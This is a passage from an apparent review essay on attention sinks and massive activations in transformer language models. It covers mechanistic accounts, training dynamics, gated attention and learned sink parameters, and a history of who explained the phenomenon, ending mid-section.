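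Earlier findings had narrowed the search for the researchers who traced the weights in 2026. Xiao and colleagues had shown how much models depend on the first token, and quantization engineers had connected the no-op to outliers. The 2024 study of massive activations had located the extreme values in particular layers and coordinates, and Ran-Milo and colleagues write that they build directly on it. They also credit a 2025 post by Jack Dial, who had followed one of GPT-2's sink coordinates through an early MLP layer.

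Tracing a circuit does not establish its purpose. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that they explain how GPT-2 can implement a sink, but not why the sink is useful.

### No-op or broadcast

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) set a sink's value vector to zero in image models while leaving its attention weight unchanged. Xiao and colleagues and Han and colleagues had not run this test on Llama-2 in 2023.

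They contrast the no-op with a broadcast, in which heads copy a substantial vector from the sink that is the same for every attending token. Suppose a sink gets at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the attention, no value vector is longer than $V$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. Then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

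If a head gives the sink 99% of its attention and outputs zero, and the other tokens' value vectors are at most $V = 5$ long, then the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.05 long. The other tokens get too little attention to cancel a longer one.

In the largest DINOv2 model, the sinks fell into two groups. In the early and middle layers, their value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, the vectors had ordinary lengths and added nearly the same thing to every token. Zeroing the value vectors in the first group hardly changed the model's final representations of the image, but replacing them with an ordinary token's value vector did change the representations. Zeroing the value vectors in the second group had a large effect.

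This is good evidence that both kinds exist in one model. However, replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with its counterpart from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value vector. These sinks therefore broadcast largely the same thing for every image, so they act more like a constant bias than like the store of information about the whole image that Darcet and colleagues had proposed.

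A constant can still convey information if only some tokens receive it. This is the idea behind Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, which proposes that sinks "catch, tag and release" tokens. The paper illustrates this with a list of numbers divided by a separator, where the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator. Take the list 4, 9, separator, 2, 6:

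1. In the first layer, 2 and 6 attend almost entirely to the separator and copy a large constant from it, the tag. The causal mask prevents 4 and 9 from attending to the separator, so they get no tag.
2. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to the tagged numbers and ignores the rest. The output is 4, the average of 2 and 6.

The separator is a sink by the usual measure, but the model can't solve the task this way if the separator's value vector is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues write that such tasks require the mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a particular choice of weights works, not that every solution must use a sink.

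They also looked for tagging in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs for tokens clustered by which sink each token attended to. Similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. The tags could therefore be useful to later layers, but this doesn't show that later layers use them.

To test whether they do, the researchers compared three ways of removing half the model's weights. Two standard methods lost some of the sinks, while a third, designed to preserve the simple weight structure that produces sinks, kept them. The three compressed models did about equally well on a knowledge test with no examples in the prompt, but the third began to outperform the others as the researchers added up to five examples. This would make sense if sinks act as tags that separate one example from the next. But the methods also differ in what else they remove,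 so something other than sinks could be the cause.

Zhang and colleagues apply their explanation to sinks that appear later in a text and depend on its content. They don't dispute the no-op explanation for the first token, and the two are compatible. The evidence for a no-op at the first token of language models remains fairly strong. Gu and colleagues measured short value vectors there, and Xu found that some early induction heads later turned into sink heads, after which removing them no longer hurt the model's ability to continue repeated text. In OLMo 1B, induction heads had formed by 23 billion training tokens, but it took 264 billion for half of all heads to have a sink. A head may need a no-op only after it has learned a function.

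Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks have a more specific purpose, letting heads concentrate on nearby words when distant ones don't help. When they computed the training loss only on tokens after position 1,024, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%. When they used only tokens after position 2,048, it was as low as 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts.

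This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing account of Barbero and colleagues, who found more sinks in models trained on longer texts. But the experiments differ in an important way. If early tokens don't have to predict anything, the model can use any of them as a sink. The largest activation in the first of these models was about ten times the usual size, so some token probably still had a special role. A measure that counts only the first token would miss a sink on a later one.

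### Softmax or collapsed representations

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations in Qwen3-4B appear in the MLP of layer 7. Once they appear, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every text. Shi, Wang and colleagues attribute sinks to this loss of variation rather than to "an artifact of the softmax operation". Most researchers since 2023 have attributed them to softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to one.

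In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues masked part of the first token's vector before each later attention layer, starting with the coordinates that normalization enlarges most. Masking 10% of the coordinates weakened the sink and raised the average score on five tests from 64.43 to 64.91. Masking all of them lowered the score to 37.89. The researchers conclude that models benefit from weakening the sink but not from removing it.

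Neither result rules out softmax as the cause, because the researchers never changed it. When Gu and colleagues replaced it with unscaled sigmoid attention, sinks almost vanished. The models that Sun and colleagues trained with different normalization also had sinks without massive activations. Shi and colleagues already saw a sink in layer 7's attention, which runs before that layer's MLP. They attribute the sink to a fixed direction that formed earlier, but if so, the sink doesn't begin in the single layer their title refers to.

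The full mask doesn't really remove the sink either. If the attention layers have no biases, the mask turns the first token into the empty token that Miller proposed in 2023, which has an attention score of 0 with every query. A model that has learned to give its sink a high attention score fails when that score suddenly becomes 0. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the full mask in place, its average benchmark score was 62.24, so most of the damage came from the sudden change.

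The researchers are partly answering different questions. Softmax explains why an inactive head needs an empty token to attend to, and the collapsed vector explains how the first token gets a key that suits so many heads.

Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that softmax alone explains the sink. They point out that sigmoid attention also removes the averaging that makes the first token stand out, so a model may lose its sink because it can no longer tell which token is first. They also trained a model that keeps softmax but rescales each head's output to a standard size. It had hardly any sink, so the sum-to-one rule isn't enough to produce one. But the no-op explanation would also predict this result, because attending to a short value vector no longer keeps a head's output small if the model then enlarges it to the standard size.

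### Architecture or optimizer

The last dispute concerns the size of massive activations. In 2023, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed the Adam optimizer for outliers that line up with single coordinates, while Sun and colleagues attribute massive activations to where normalization is placed. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied how training regulates these activations, mostly in a 51-million-parameter model and in saved versions of the Pythia models.

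The researchers found that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, limits the growth. In the small model, activations normally rise and then decline. When they turned off weight decay near the peak, the typical activation at the sink token kept rising. With weight decay on and a constant learning rate, it fell by 11%.

Let $m$ be the size of a massive activation and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. The activation stops growing when the optimizer's push, as a fraction of the weights' size, equals $\lambda$. If that fraction falls as $1/m^2$, then

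$$\frac{1}{m_{\text{peak}}^2} \propto \lambda, \qquad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/2}$$

Quadrupling the decay should therefore halve the peak, which is close to what they measured. But they chose the $1/m^2$ law to fit the measured peaks, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the law.

The optimizer also keeps the large coordinates from decaying. In Pythia-410m, the gradients alone would make the relevant weights grow by a fraction of about 0.0001, far less than the decay of 0.01. AdamW, a common version of Adam, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which amplifies small but persistent gradients enough to outweigh the decay. Chance determines which coordinates become large. Three versions of Pythia-410m, trained from different random starting points, had none of their three largest coordinates in common.

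One proposed benefit of large activations is that they protect the first token from large gradients during training. McClendon and colleagues build on work by Chen, Lin and Yao, who noted that a token attended to by many others also receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides the gradient that reaches a token by the size of the token's vector, so a very large vector reduces the accumulated gradient at the first token. When Chen and colleagues reduced the gradients in another way, massive activations shrank but sinks remained.

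Both the architecture and the optimizer affect how large a model's most extreme activations become. Sun and colleagues kept AdamW and reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 by changing only the normalization. When they kept the standard architecture and turned off weight decay, the largest activation rose to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 34%. Guo and colleagues had removed massive activations from a small model by replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, and the model still had sinks, so a head can have a sink without massive activations.

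## 2025 and 2026: Models are given another way to do nothing

If heads attend to sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output almost nothing, a model that has another way to do so should form no sinks. Training a model with a changed architecture tests this explanation more directly than inspecting a finished model. Researchers had run such tests since 2023, mostly on models with about a billion parameters or fewer. In 2025, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team gave much larger models such an alternative to sinks.

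### One learned number per head

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax. Calling this number $b$, the attention weights are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

With $b = 0$, this is the formula that Miller proposed in 2023. Learning $b$ lets the model raise the score of the built-in empty token instead of lowering the scores of all the real ones. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so it needs only 2,304 values of $b$ among its 117 billion parameters.

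Although $b$ is the same for every attending token, a head can still be active for some tokens and inactive for others, because the ordinary scores depend on the query. MIT HAN Lab contrasts $b$ with the learnable sink token of 2023, whose key can match some queries better than others.

A constant is less suitable when the length of the text varies. If all ordinary tokens score 0, reducing their combined share of attention to 1% takes a $b$ of about 9.4 for 128 tokens and 16.4 for 131,072, the longest text the models are designed for. Half of the layers limit this problem because each token in them can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. A built-in sink is also especially useful in those layers, since most tokens of a long text can't attend to the first token. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason, and says only that $b$ lets a head attend to no tokens.

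The model card describes the number as similar to Miller's proposal and to the attention sinks of Xiao and colleagues, and cites both. MIT HAN Lab's account overstates this by describing it as an explicit attribution to StreamingLLM, and the formula is closer to Miller's.

### Whether the first token stops being a sink

OpenAI published no comparison with a model that lacks the number, so the release alone doesn't test the explanation. Researchers who inspected the finished models disagree about whether they have sinks and massive activations. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, report that gpt-oss has neither at real tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports both at the first token in gpt-oss-20b, with sinks mainly in the middle layers. There, the share of heads with a sink rises and falls from one layer to the next,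 possibly because only every other layer can attend to the whole text.

Qiu and colleagues averaged their attention maps over all layers, which could make such a pattern look weak. Massive activations usually persist through many layers, so averaging is less likely to hide them, and the disagreement remains.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss still needs the first token because $b$ has no value vector. A head can use $b$ to add nothing, but not to add a constant. Gu and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because an extra key with a value of zero was enough to remove first-token sinks from a small model. However, that key could match some queries better than others, which $b$ cannot do.

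In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company MiniMax ran a controlled comparison of a 10-billion-parameter pilot model trained with and without a learned number like OpenAI's. In some heads, most of the attention that would otherwise go to a sink went to the learned number, while in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity didn't consistently improve, and they left the number out of their final design.

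This mixed result may arise because a head keeps whichever sink it develops first during training. Softmax passes almost no gradient through a weight close to zero, so if the first token already receives nearly all of a head's attention, training would barely raise $b$.

### A gate on each head's output

The Qwen team took a different approach in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (May 2025), which compares more than 30 variants. The most successful one puts a gate between the weighted sum of the value vectors, $o_i$, and the matrix that maps it back to the residual stream:

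$$o_i' = o_i \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i W^G)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalized vector of the attending token, $W^G$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Bondarenko and colleagues had used one multiplier per head in 2023. The Qwen team tried that too, but got slightly better results with a separate multiplier for each of a head's 128 coordinates.

For the main comparison, the team trained models on 400 billion tokens. The models have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. In the table, the largest activation is the maximum activation in each layer, averaged over the layers.

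| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one multiplier per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one multiplier per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every token | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
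| On the output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The gate in the last row is the best control. It has the same form as the successful gate but can never reduce an output by more than half, so it still doesn't let a head do nothing. With this gate, the sink stayed almost as strong as before.

The gates in the other rows each weakened the sink but left at least 29% of the attention on the first token. They show that a head needs a way to switch off for some tokens and not others, independently of other heads. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it shrinks that token's value equally for every later token. A multiplier that is the same for every token can't switch a head off for only some of them. If all heads share one gate, they can't switch off for different tokens.

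The team also measured the average size of the numbers in the heads' outputs. In the gated model, the gate reduced this average from 0.71 to 0.05, which is about the same as in the ordinary model. Heads with a gate therefore write about as little as heads with a sink, as the no-op explanation predicts. But an average can't show whether they write little at the same tokens.

In 2026 a different group, Sun and colleagues, repeated the test with a different kind of model and found the same pattern. Their model was Llama-style, with 7 billion parameters. When the gate depended on the current token's vector, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 4.5% with a multiplier for each coordinate, 6.4% with one for each head, and 31% with one for all heads. The share was between 41% and 44% with gates that ignored the text, and 41% with a gate that depended only on position.

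### What the gate improves

The gate added 201 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.761, whereas adding 400 million parameters to the MLPs lowered it only to 5.964. This doesn't show that sinks make a model worse, because the gate that can't go below 0.5 kept the sink and still achieved almost half of the improvement. The Qwen team attributes part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value and output matrices act as one linear map, and the gate makes the combination more expressive. In Sun and colleagues' model, the same kind of gate hardly changed perplexity (10.0 against 10.1).

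Gated models also trained more reliably. The Qwen team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and 48 layers on a trillion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.008, the model without the gate failed to train, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.08, better than either model reached at a lower rate. The team suggests that smaller activations cause fewer rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic. That can't be the whole explanation, because capping the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at 100 or 300 didn't make the ungated model converge at that rate.

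The largest difference appeared on long texts. The team took 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. It then extended their context length to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that changes how a model encodes position. The table shows scores on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts.

| Length of text | Ordinary model | Gated model |
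|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 4,000, after YaRN | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Before the extension, the two models were about equally good, so the sink did no visible harm at lengths the model had been trained on. The team hypothesizes that YaRN disturbs a pattern of attention scores that a sink depends on and a gate doesn't. A second reason may be that a sink, unlike a gate, needs a higher score as the text gets longer. Length can't explain everything, though, because the ordinary model also lost six points on texts of 4,000 tokens.

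### Massive activations without sinks, and the reverse

Sinks and massive activations often don't disappear together, although the simplest version of the explanation predicts that they should. The gate on value vectors reduced the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 30% of the attention on the first token. The normalization changes that Sun and colleagues tested also removed most of the extreme values but kept the sinks. Their models trained without a loss on early tokens showed the reverse, with few sinks at the first token but activations of up to 42,365, compared with the usual 3,818.

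Researchers disagree about whether removing a model's massive activations makes it perform worse. Sun and colleagues replaced normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, and perplexity didn't get worse. When Qiu and colleagues made a similar change in a 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. The two results may be compatible if normalization matters mainly because it allows faster training. Sun and colleagues' standard learning rate was 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043, but the altered model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried.

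Gates and learned numbers also leave another kind of outlier in place. Qiu and colleagues found that in both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, a Qwen model with gated attention, a few coordinates of the residual stream are large at nearly every token. They call them "residual sinks" because they think these coordinates do for normalization what attention sinks do for softmax. A large coordinate makes normalization shrink all the others. The model then multiplies the large coordinate by a tiny learned weight, much as it gives a sink token a short value vector. In one model, such a weight is as low as 0.004, while most weights are close to 1.

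If that is right, a gate after each normalization layer should make these outliers unnecessary too. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, adding such gates reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. The researchers say they don't know why models need this rescaling.

### Removing a sink and removing the need for it

Earlier experiments had shown that trained models can collapse when someone deletes the first token or sets its massive activations to zero. Qiu and colleagues instead capped the values in the residual stream during training.

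| Cap | Loss without gated attention | Loss with gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 10 | Training failed | 1.960 |

Training without the gate also failed when activations were capped at 100, while even a cap of 10 did little harm to the model with the gate. This suggests that the ordinary model needs large values because it has no better way to do nothing. But one of Sun and colleagues' normalization variants learned without a gate even though its activations never exceeded 92. The failure may therefore come partly from the abrupt cap rather than from the lack of large values.

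Changing softmax can also remove the need for a sink. Ran-Milo's training runs supported the proof that ReLU attention can solve the trigger task without one. Su and colleagues describe Softpick, a replacement for softmax whose weights don't have to sum to one. Models with 340 million parameters that used Softpick had no sinks or massive activations.

### Uneven adoption

By early 2026, both kinds of change were in use in large open-weight models, the learned number in gpt-oss and the gate in Qwen3-Next. Qiu and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next had weaker sinks than an ordinary Qwen3 model, and that its largest activation was 38.5, compared with over 1,000 in the Qwen3 model. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is less informative than the controlled ones.

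MiniMax-M3, which MiniMax released in 2026, doesn't use the learned number. To save computation, each token attends to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens, which a small additional network selects. Lai and colleagues at first forced the model to include the block with the first token. When they dropped this rule, the network learned to select that block anyway. Because the network selects it for nearly every token, the researchers had to split the work on frequently selected blocks among many parts of the GPU. MiniMax had tested an alternative, but apparently found it easier to accommodate the sink than to remove it.

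### Which questions the tests answer

These experiments come closer to settling why heads need a sink than any of the other four questions. A head needs a way to output almost nothing for some tokens but not others, and it uses a sink if the architecture offers nothing better. The gated models keep softmax and its sum-to-one rule, so the rule leads to sinks only when a head has no other effective way to output almost nothing. The small outputs after gating also support the view that most first-token sinks act as no-ops.

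A trained model may fail when it loses the sink it relies on, but a model trained with a suitable gate predicts text at least as well without one. The tests don't explain why the sink forms on the first token in ordinary models or which weights cause this. They also can't distinguish the no-op account from Barbero and colleagues' over-mixing account, because a gate that turns off a head's output also stops the head from mixing information between tokens.

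## Who answered which question: testing the common account

According to the common account of attention sinks, everyone who plotted attention maps saw the stripe, but nobody explained it until engineers did so because it was breaking their systems. Xiao's 2025 retrospective for MIT HAN Lab comes close to this version. Xiao describes the mechanism as "hiding in plain sight" and attributes the discovery to investigating details "that others might overlook", but also credits the BERT researchers of 2019 with the no-op idea.

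The common account is appealing because interpretability researchers saw the stripe for four years and mostly filtered it out, while engineers whose chatbots wrote nonsense after 1,000 tokens could not ignore the problem. The engineers' remedy, StreamingLLM, also spread quickly. MIT HAN Lab reports that Intel, Hugging Face and NVIDIA had all built it into their software by January 2024, four months after the paper appeared. Vig in 2019 and Kobayashi and colleagues in 2020 had proposed giving heads somewhere else to put their attention, but neither proposal came with an experiment.

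Whether the account is right depends on which of the five questions one has in mind.

### Credit, question by question

| Question | First proposed answer | First strong evidence | Authors' field | What prompted the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a sink do for the head? | Vig, 2019, and Clark and colleagues, 2019: it lets the head do nothing | Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020 | Language analysis | Curiosity about what models learn about language |
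| Why do heads need one? | Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023: softmax gives no other easy way to output nothing | Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023 | Quantization | Models that lost accuracy at 8 bits |
| Why does it sit where it does? | Clark and colleagues, 2019: SEP is always present. Xiao and colleagues, 2023: all later tokens can attend to the first | Gu and colleagues, 2024, and Kaul and colleagues, 2024 | Language analysis and streaming, then training studies | Curiosity about language, long conversations, then the sinks themselves |
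| Which weights build it? | Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021: MLP outliers give SEP its key | Yona and colleagues, 2025, and Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Quantization, then studies of mechanism | Accuracy lost at 8 bits, then models that failed to repeat a word, then the link between sinks and massive activations |
| What breaks without it? | Han and colleagues, 2023, and Xiao and colleagues, 2023: the model's predictions collapse | The same two papers | Long-text generation | A sliding window that failed |

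Judgments about which evidence is strong can differ, so some of these cells could reasonably be filled in differently. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how little heads copy from SEP, but didn't change anything in the model. Someone who insists on an intervention would instead credit Gu and colleagues, who lengthened a sink's value vector in 2024 and saw attention move away from it. By that standard, the language analysts had the right idea five years before anyone tested it properly.

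The second row is open to a similar objection, since Gu and colleagues isolated the sum-to-one rule more cleanly. On that view, the idea would still come from quantization research, but the strongest evidence for it would not.

The last row gives the engineers slightly too much credit. Olsson and colleagues had noted in 2022 that some heads scored unusually low without a start marker, though only in a footnote about test design.

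The question about the weights is the hardest to credit to a single group. Vig had already shown in March 2019 that a few coordinates determine one head's attention to SEP. Peng and colleagues also credit Nicola Cancedda, who found in 2024 that the vector at BOS becomes much longer after certain layers.

### Where the account fails

Contrary to the common account, researchers had already explained the stripe. Clark and colleagues proposed and tested the no-op explanation in 2019, and Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2020 how a head can attend to a token and copy almost nothing from it. Both papers appeared before any engineer had connected the stripe to a practical problem. In 2021, circuit researchers at Anthropic gave the same explanation for induction heads.

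The engineers also drew on that answer. Both papers by Bondarenko and colleagues started from the outliers that made quantization difficult, and both used the no-op to explain them. Researchers who studied outliers without that idea explained less. Dettmers and colleagues concluded in 2022 that outliers are critical for attention, but did not explain why. Kovaleva and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear why outliers emerge. The idea from language analysis seems to have helped, but this evidence is only suggestive because the groups also differed in other ways.

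System failures did not lead directly to an explanation either. Bondarenko and two colleagues at Qualcomm linked outliers to SEP in September 2021 but did not publish their account of the cause until June 2023. In between, the main response was to work around the outliers, as LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant did. Bondarenko and colleagues complained that most earlier methods adapted quantization to the outliers without addressing why models learn them.

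These workarounds resemble what the language analysts had done when they excluded SEP and the first token from their measurements. In each case, the researchers continued their work without understanding the anomaly. Someone was more likely to look for the cause when the anomaly created a practical problem, but most of the people who had such a problem didn't look.

Needing to fix a problem doesn't guarantee that researchers will explain it correctly. Han and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues found nearly the same remedy for the same failure but explained the failure differently. A product that keeps the first four tokens works equally well whichever explanation is right.

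### Where the account holds

The case for the engineers rests mainly on the second and fifth questions. Before 2023, nobody in language analysis or circuit research is known to have argued that heads need a sink because their weights must sum to one. The argument is closely related to the no-op explanation, and Clark and colleagues included the softmax formula in their background section. But neither they nor the circuit researchers who described the resting position two years later made the argument.

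Besides describing the no-op, the engineers' explanation connected three facts that had seemed separate: the stripe, the short value vectors and the outliers that grow during training. Unlike the earlier explanations, it also made a prediction about models that didn't yet exist, which was that a model with an easier way to do nothing would have smaller outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained such models to test this.

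Nothing in the 2019 work suggested that removing a sink would damage a model. Clark and colleagues wrote that attending more or less to SEP "does not substantially change BERT's outputs", so a reader could easily have concluded that a model can do without its sink.

So the common account is roughly right about why heads need sinks and what breaks without them, and wrong about what sinks do. It hardly applies to the other two questions. Engineers proposed parts of those answers by 2023, but the strong evidence came later, from people studying sinks for their own sake or as part of some other failure.

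### Two groups or two goals

The account also assumes that engineers and interpretability researchers are different kinds of people who work in different ways. That assumption is hard to defend in this case.

The experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues would have fit in at an interpretability workshop. For their 2021 appendix, Bondarenko and colleagues used two views from Vig's visualization tool. One draws attention as lines between words, and the other breaks the match between query and key into single coordinates. In 2023, they plotted a head's attention weights, its values and the product of the two side by side. The product is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues had measured in BERT. Xiao and colleagues plotted attention maps and replaced a book's first words with line breaks.

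The people overlap as well. The 2019 BERT study had a co-author at Facebook AI Research, and Xiao began the streaming work four years later as an intern at the same company, by then renamed Meta. Mike Lewis of Meta co-wrote both LLM.int8() and the StreamingLLM paper. Three of the researchers who had classified BERT's stripes in 2019 later studied its outlier dimensions.

By 2026, the two kinds of work had become hard to separate. Sun and colleagues promise a "mechanistic account" of sinks and massive activations, and trace both through the weights. But they introduce the subject by noting that it matters for quantization, pruning, cache management and long texts.

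Peng and colleagues found a circuit in early layers that gives the first token a distinctive vector. Their training method, "Force-sink Masking", builds in this separation by reserving a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token alone. They compared a model trained this way with an ordinary model and one with gated attention. Each had over a billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. The table shows the results at the lowest of three learning rates.

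| Model | Heads with a sink at the first token | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1% | 52.26 |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.55 |
| Force-sink Masking | 71.3% | 54.60 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming the sink early helps a model learn. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the gated model did just as well with almost no sinks. Perhaps both changes help because the model no longer has to build a no-op out of ordinary parts. Peng and colleagues used circuit analysis to get a better model, which is an engineering goal.

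The groups therefore differed most clearly in what they wanted to know. Language analysts asked which grammatical relations a model had learned, and circuit researchers asked how it arrived at a particular answer. For both, a token that gets the same attention in every sentence was a nuisance. The engineers wanted the whole model to keep working with fewer bits or a smaller cache, and they couldn't ignore the sink because their changes damaged it.

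Goals don't explain everything, though. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah's 2023 study began with the same outliers that troubled the quantization engineers, but asked why they line up with single coordinates, not what they are for. Methods also differed. Bondarenko's and Xiao's teams trained models with altered attention, while almost all the earlier work on the stripe examined models that were already trained. Circuit researchers did train small models, but not to test whether a head could do without its resting position.

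### Why it took four years

Four years passed between the first measurements of the stripe and the first argument for why attention heads need it. The delay has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

**The matter seemed settled.** If people thought the no-op was established, they had little reason to ask more. The best evidence that some did think so is a change of wording. In 2019, Clark and colleagues wrote that they "speculate" that SEP might serve as a no-op, though their introduction puts it a little more firmly. Two years later, Bondarenko and colleagues wrote that the study "has shown" this. They, at least, were treating a guess as a fact, since Clark and colleagues had not supported it with a stronger test.

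Later papers don't fit this explanation so well:

| Authors and year | Treatment of the 2019 BERT study |
|---|---|
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2021 | Cite it as having shown that attention to SEP is a no-op |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, 2023 | Cite it as having argued this, and find their own observations in line with it |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | Don't cite it, and present BERT's attention to SEP as their own finding |
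| MIT HAN Lab, 2025 | Quotes it, including the no-op |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Don't cite it, and trace early evidence of sinks to the 2021 work on BERT's outlier dimensions |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Don't cite it, but cite the 2021 circuit research as the source of their approach |

From 2023 on, researchers seem to have forgotten the earlier work rather than treated it as settled, since a settled result usually gets a citation. Xiao and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper by Kevin Clark and colleagues. The only Clark in their reference list is Peter Clark, who helped write the science questions they used as a test, and their review of earlier research covers three topics, all about long texts. Sun and colleagues call sinks a "learned workaround" for the lack of a gate, which is close to what Bondarenko and colleagues wrote in 2023 and builds on an idea from 2019.

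Six texts are too few to show how the whole literature treats the BERT study, and authors can know a paper without citing it. Still, the 2019 result would have been easy to miss. The paper's abstract mentions attention to "delimiter tokens" but not the no-op. Other researchers wrote of "null attention", a "resting position" or outliers, and nobody used the term "attention sink" before 2023, so an engineer trying to find out why a model fails without its first token would have had no obvious term to search for.

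**The anomaly didn't affect the questions people were asking.** This explanation has the most evidence. Ignoring SEP barely changed the accuracy of most of the heads that Clark and colleagues tested for grammar. They suggested extending their work on syntax by testing whether attention captures the same relations in other languages. Activation patching cancels out whatever the two prompts share.

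It also explains who noticed what. Researchers who shortened a model's memory found the damage, and those who rounded its numbers found the link to outliers. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the language analysts were curious enough about the stripe to devote a subsection, a gradient test and later a new measure to it. They stopped once they knew that heads copy little from SEP, which was enough to tell them how to read an attention map.

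**The field was small.** This explanation is plausible for circuit research, which had barely begun on language models in 2021, but less so for language analysis, where Clark and colleagues already referred to "a growing body of research" in 2019. The field's size also doesn't explain which topics researchers chose to study. For example, Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that handle names, although more than half of all attention in that model goes to the first token.

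More people would presumably have helped. By 2026, Su and colleagues could review more than 200 studies. But most of that growth came after sinks had a name and a practical use, and research on language models as a whole was growing too. It is hard to tell whether there was less work earlier because the field had too few researchers or because few of them were interested in sinks.

**The models that made attention sinks a practical problem didn't exist yet.** This is largely true for streaming. StreamingLLM works with models that encode the distance between tokens, and Xiao and colleagues tested two such encoding schemes, which they date to 2021 and 2022. GPT-2 instead has a learned vector for each position and a limited number of positions, so nobody could simply have let it generate text indefinitely.

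Longformer, a model from 2020, had already combined sliding windows with a few tokens that every other token can attend to. Its developers chose those tokens to suit particular tasks, but the tokens may also have given heads a permanent place to put attention they didn't need elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues point out that models of this type had to be trained from scratch. The collapse appears when someone applies a plain window to a model trained with full attention, and there was little reason to do that before large pretrained models became widely available.

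The explanation fails for quantization. BERT, the model that lost 12 points at 8 bits in 2021, had been available since 2018, and other engineers had quantized it as early as 2019. But Bondarenko and colleagues note that the earlier methods for BERT all trained the model further with simulated rounding, and treated direct conversion as a weak baseline at best. Such training lets a model adapt to the rounding, so it would have hidden much of the problem.

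The lack of suitable models can thus explain why researchers discovered only in 2023 that removing a sink damages a model, but not why nobody had already tested the reason heads need one. Bondarenko and colleagues ran that test on a BERT the same size as the one Clark and colleagues had studied four years earlier.

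## How researchers choose which anomalies to pursue

The researchers who measured the stripe in 2019 returned to studying grammar rather than asking why attention heads need it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought such choices were normal and mostly sensible. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists in an established field spend most of their time solving puzzles within an accepted theory. They often meet results that don't fit the theory, and they usually set them aside, because someone who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done.

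This patience can be justified. For about sixty years, Newton's theory seemed to predict only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to Earth. Some people proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750, Alexis Clairaut showed that the earlier calculations were wrong and the law didn't need to change.

Kuhn also wrote that scientists may lose patience with an anomaly when it calls a basic assumption into question or interferes with something people need, as errors in astronomy did with calendar design before Copernicus. Attention sinks became a research topic largely because they interfered with 8-bit models and long conversations.

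### Anomalies with no theory to contradict

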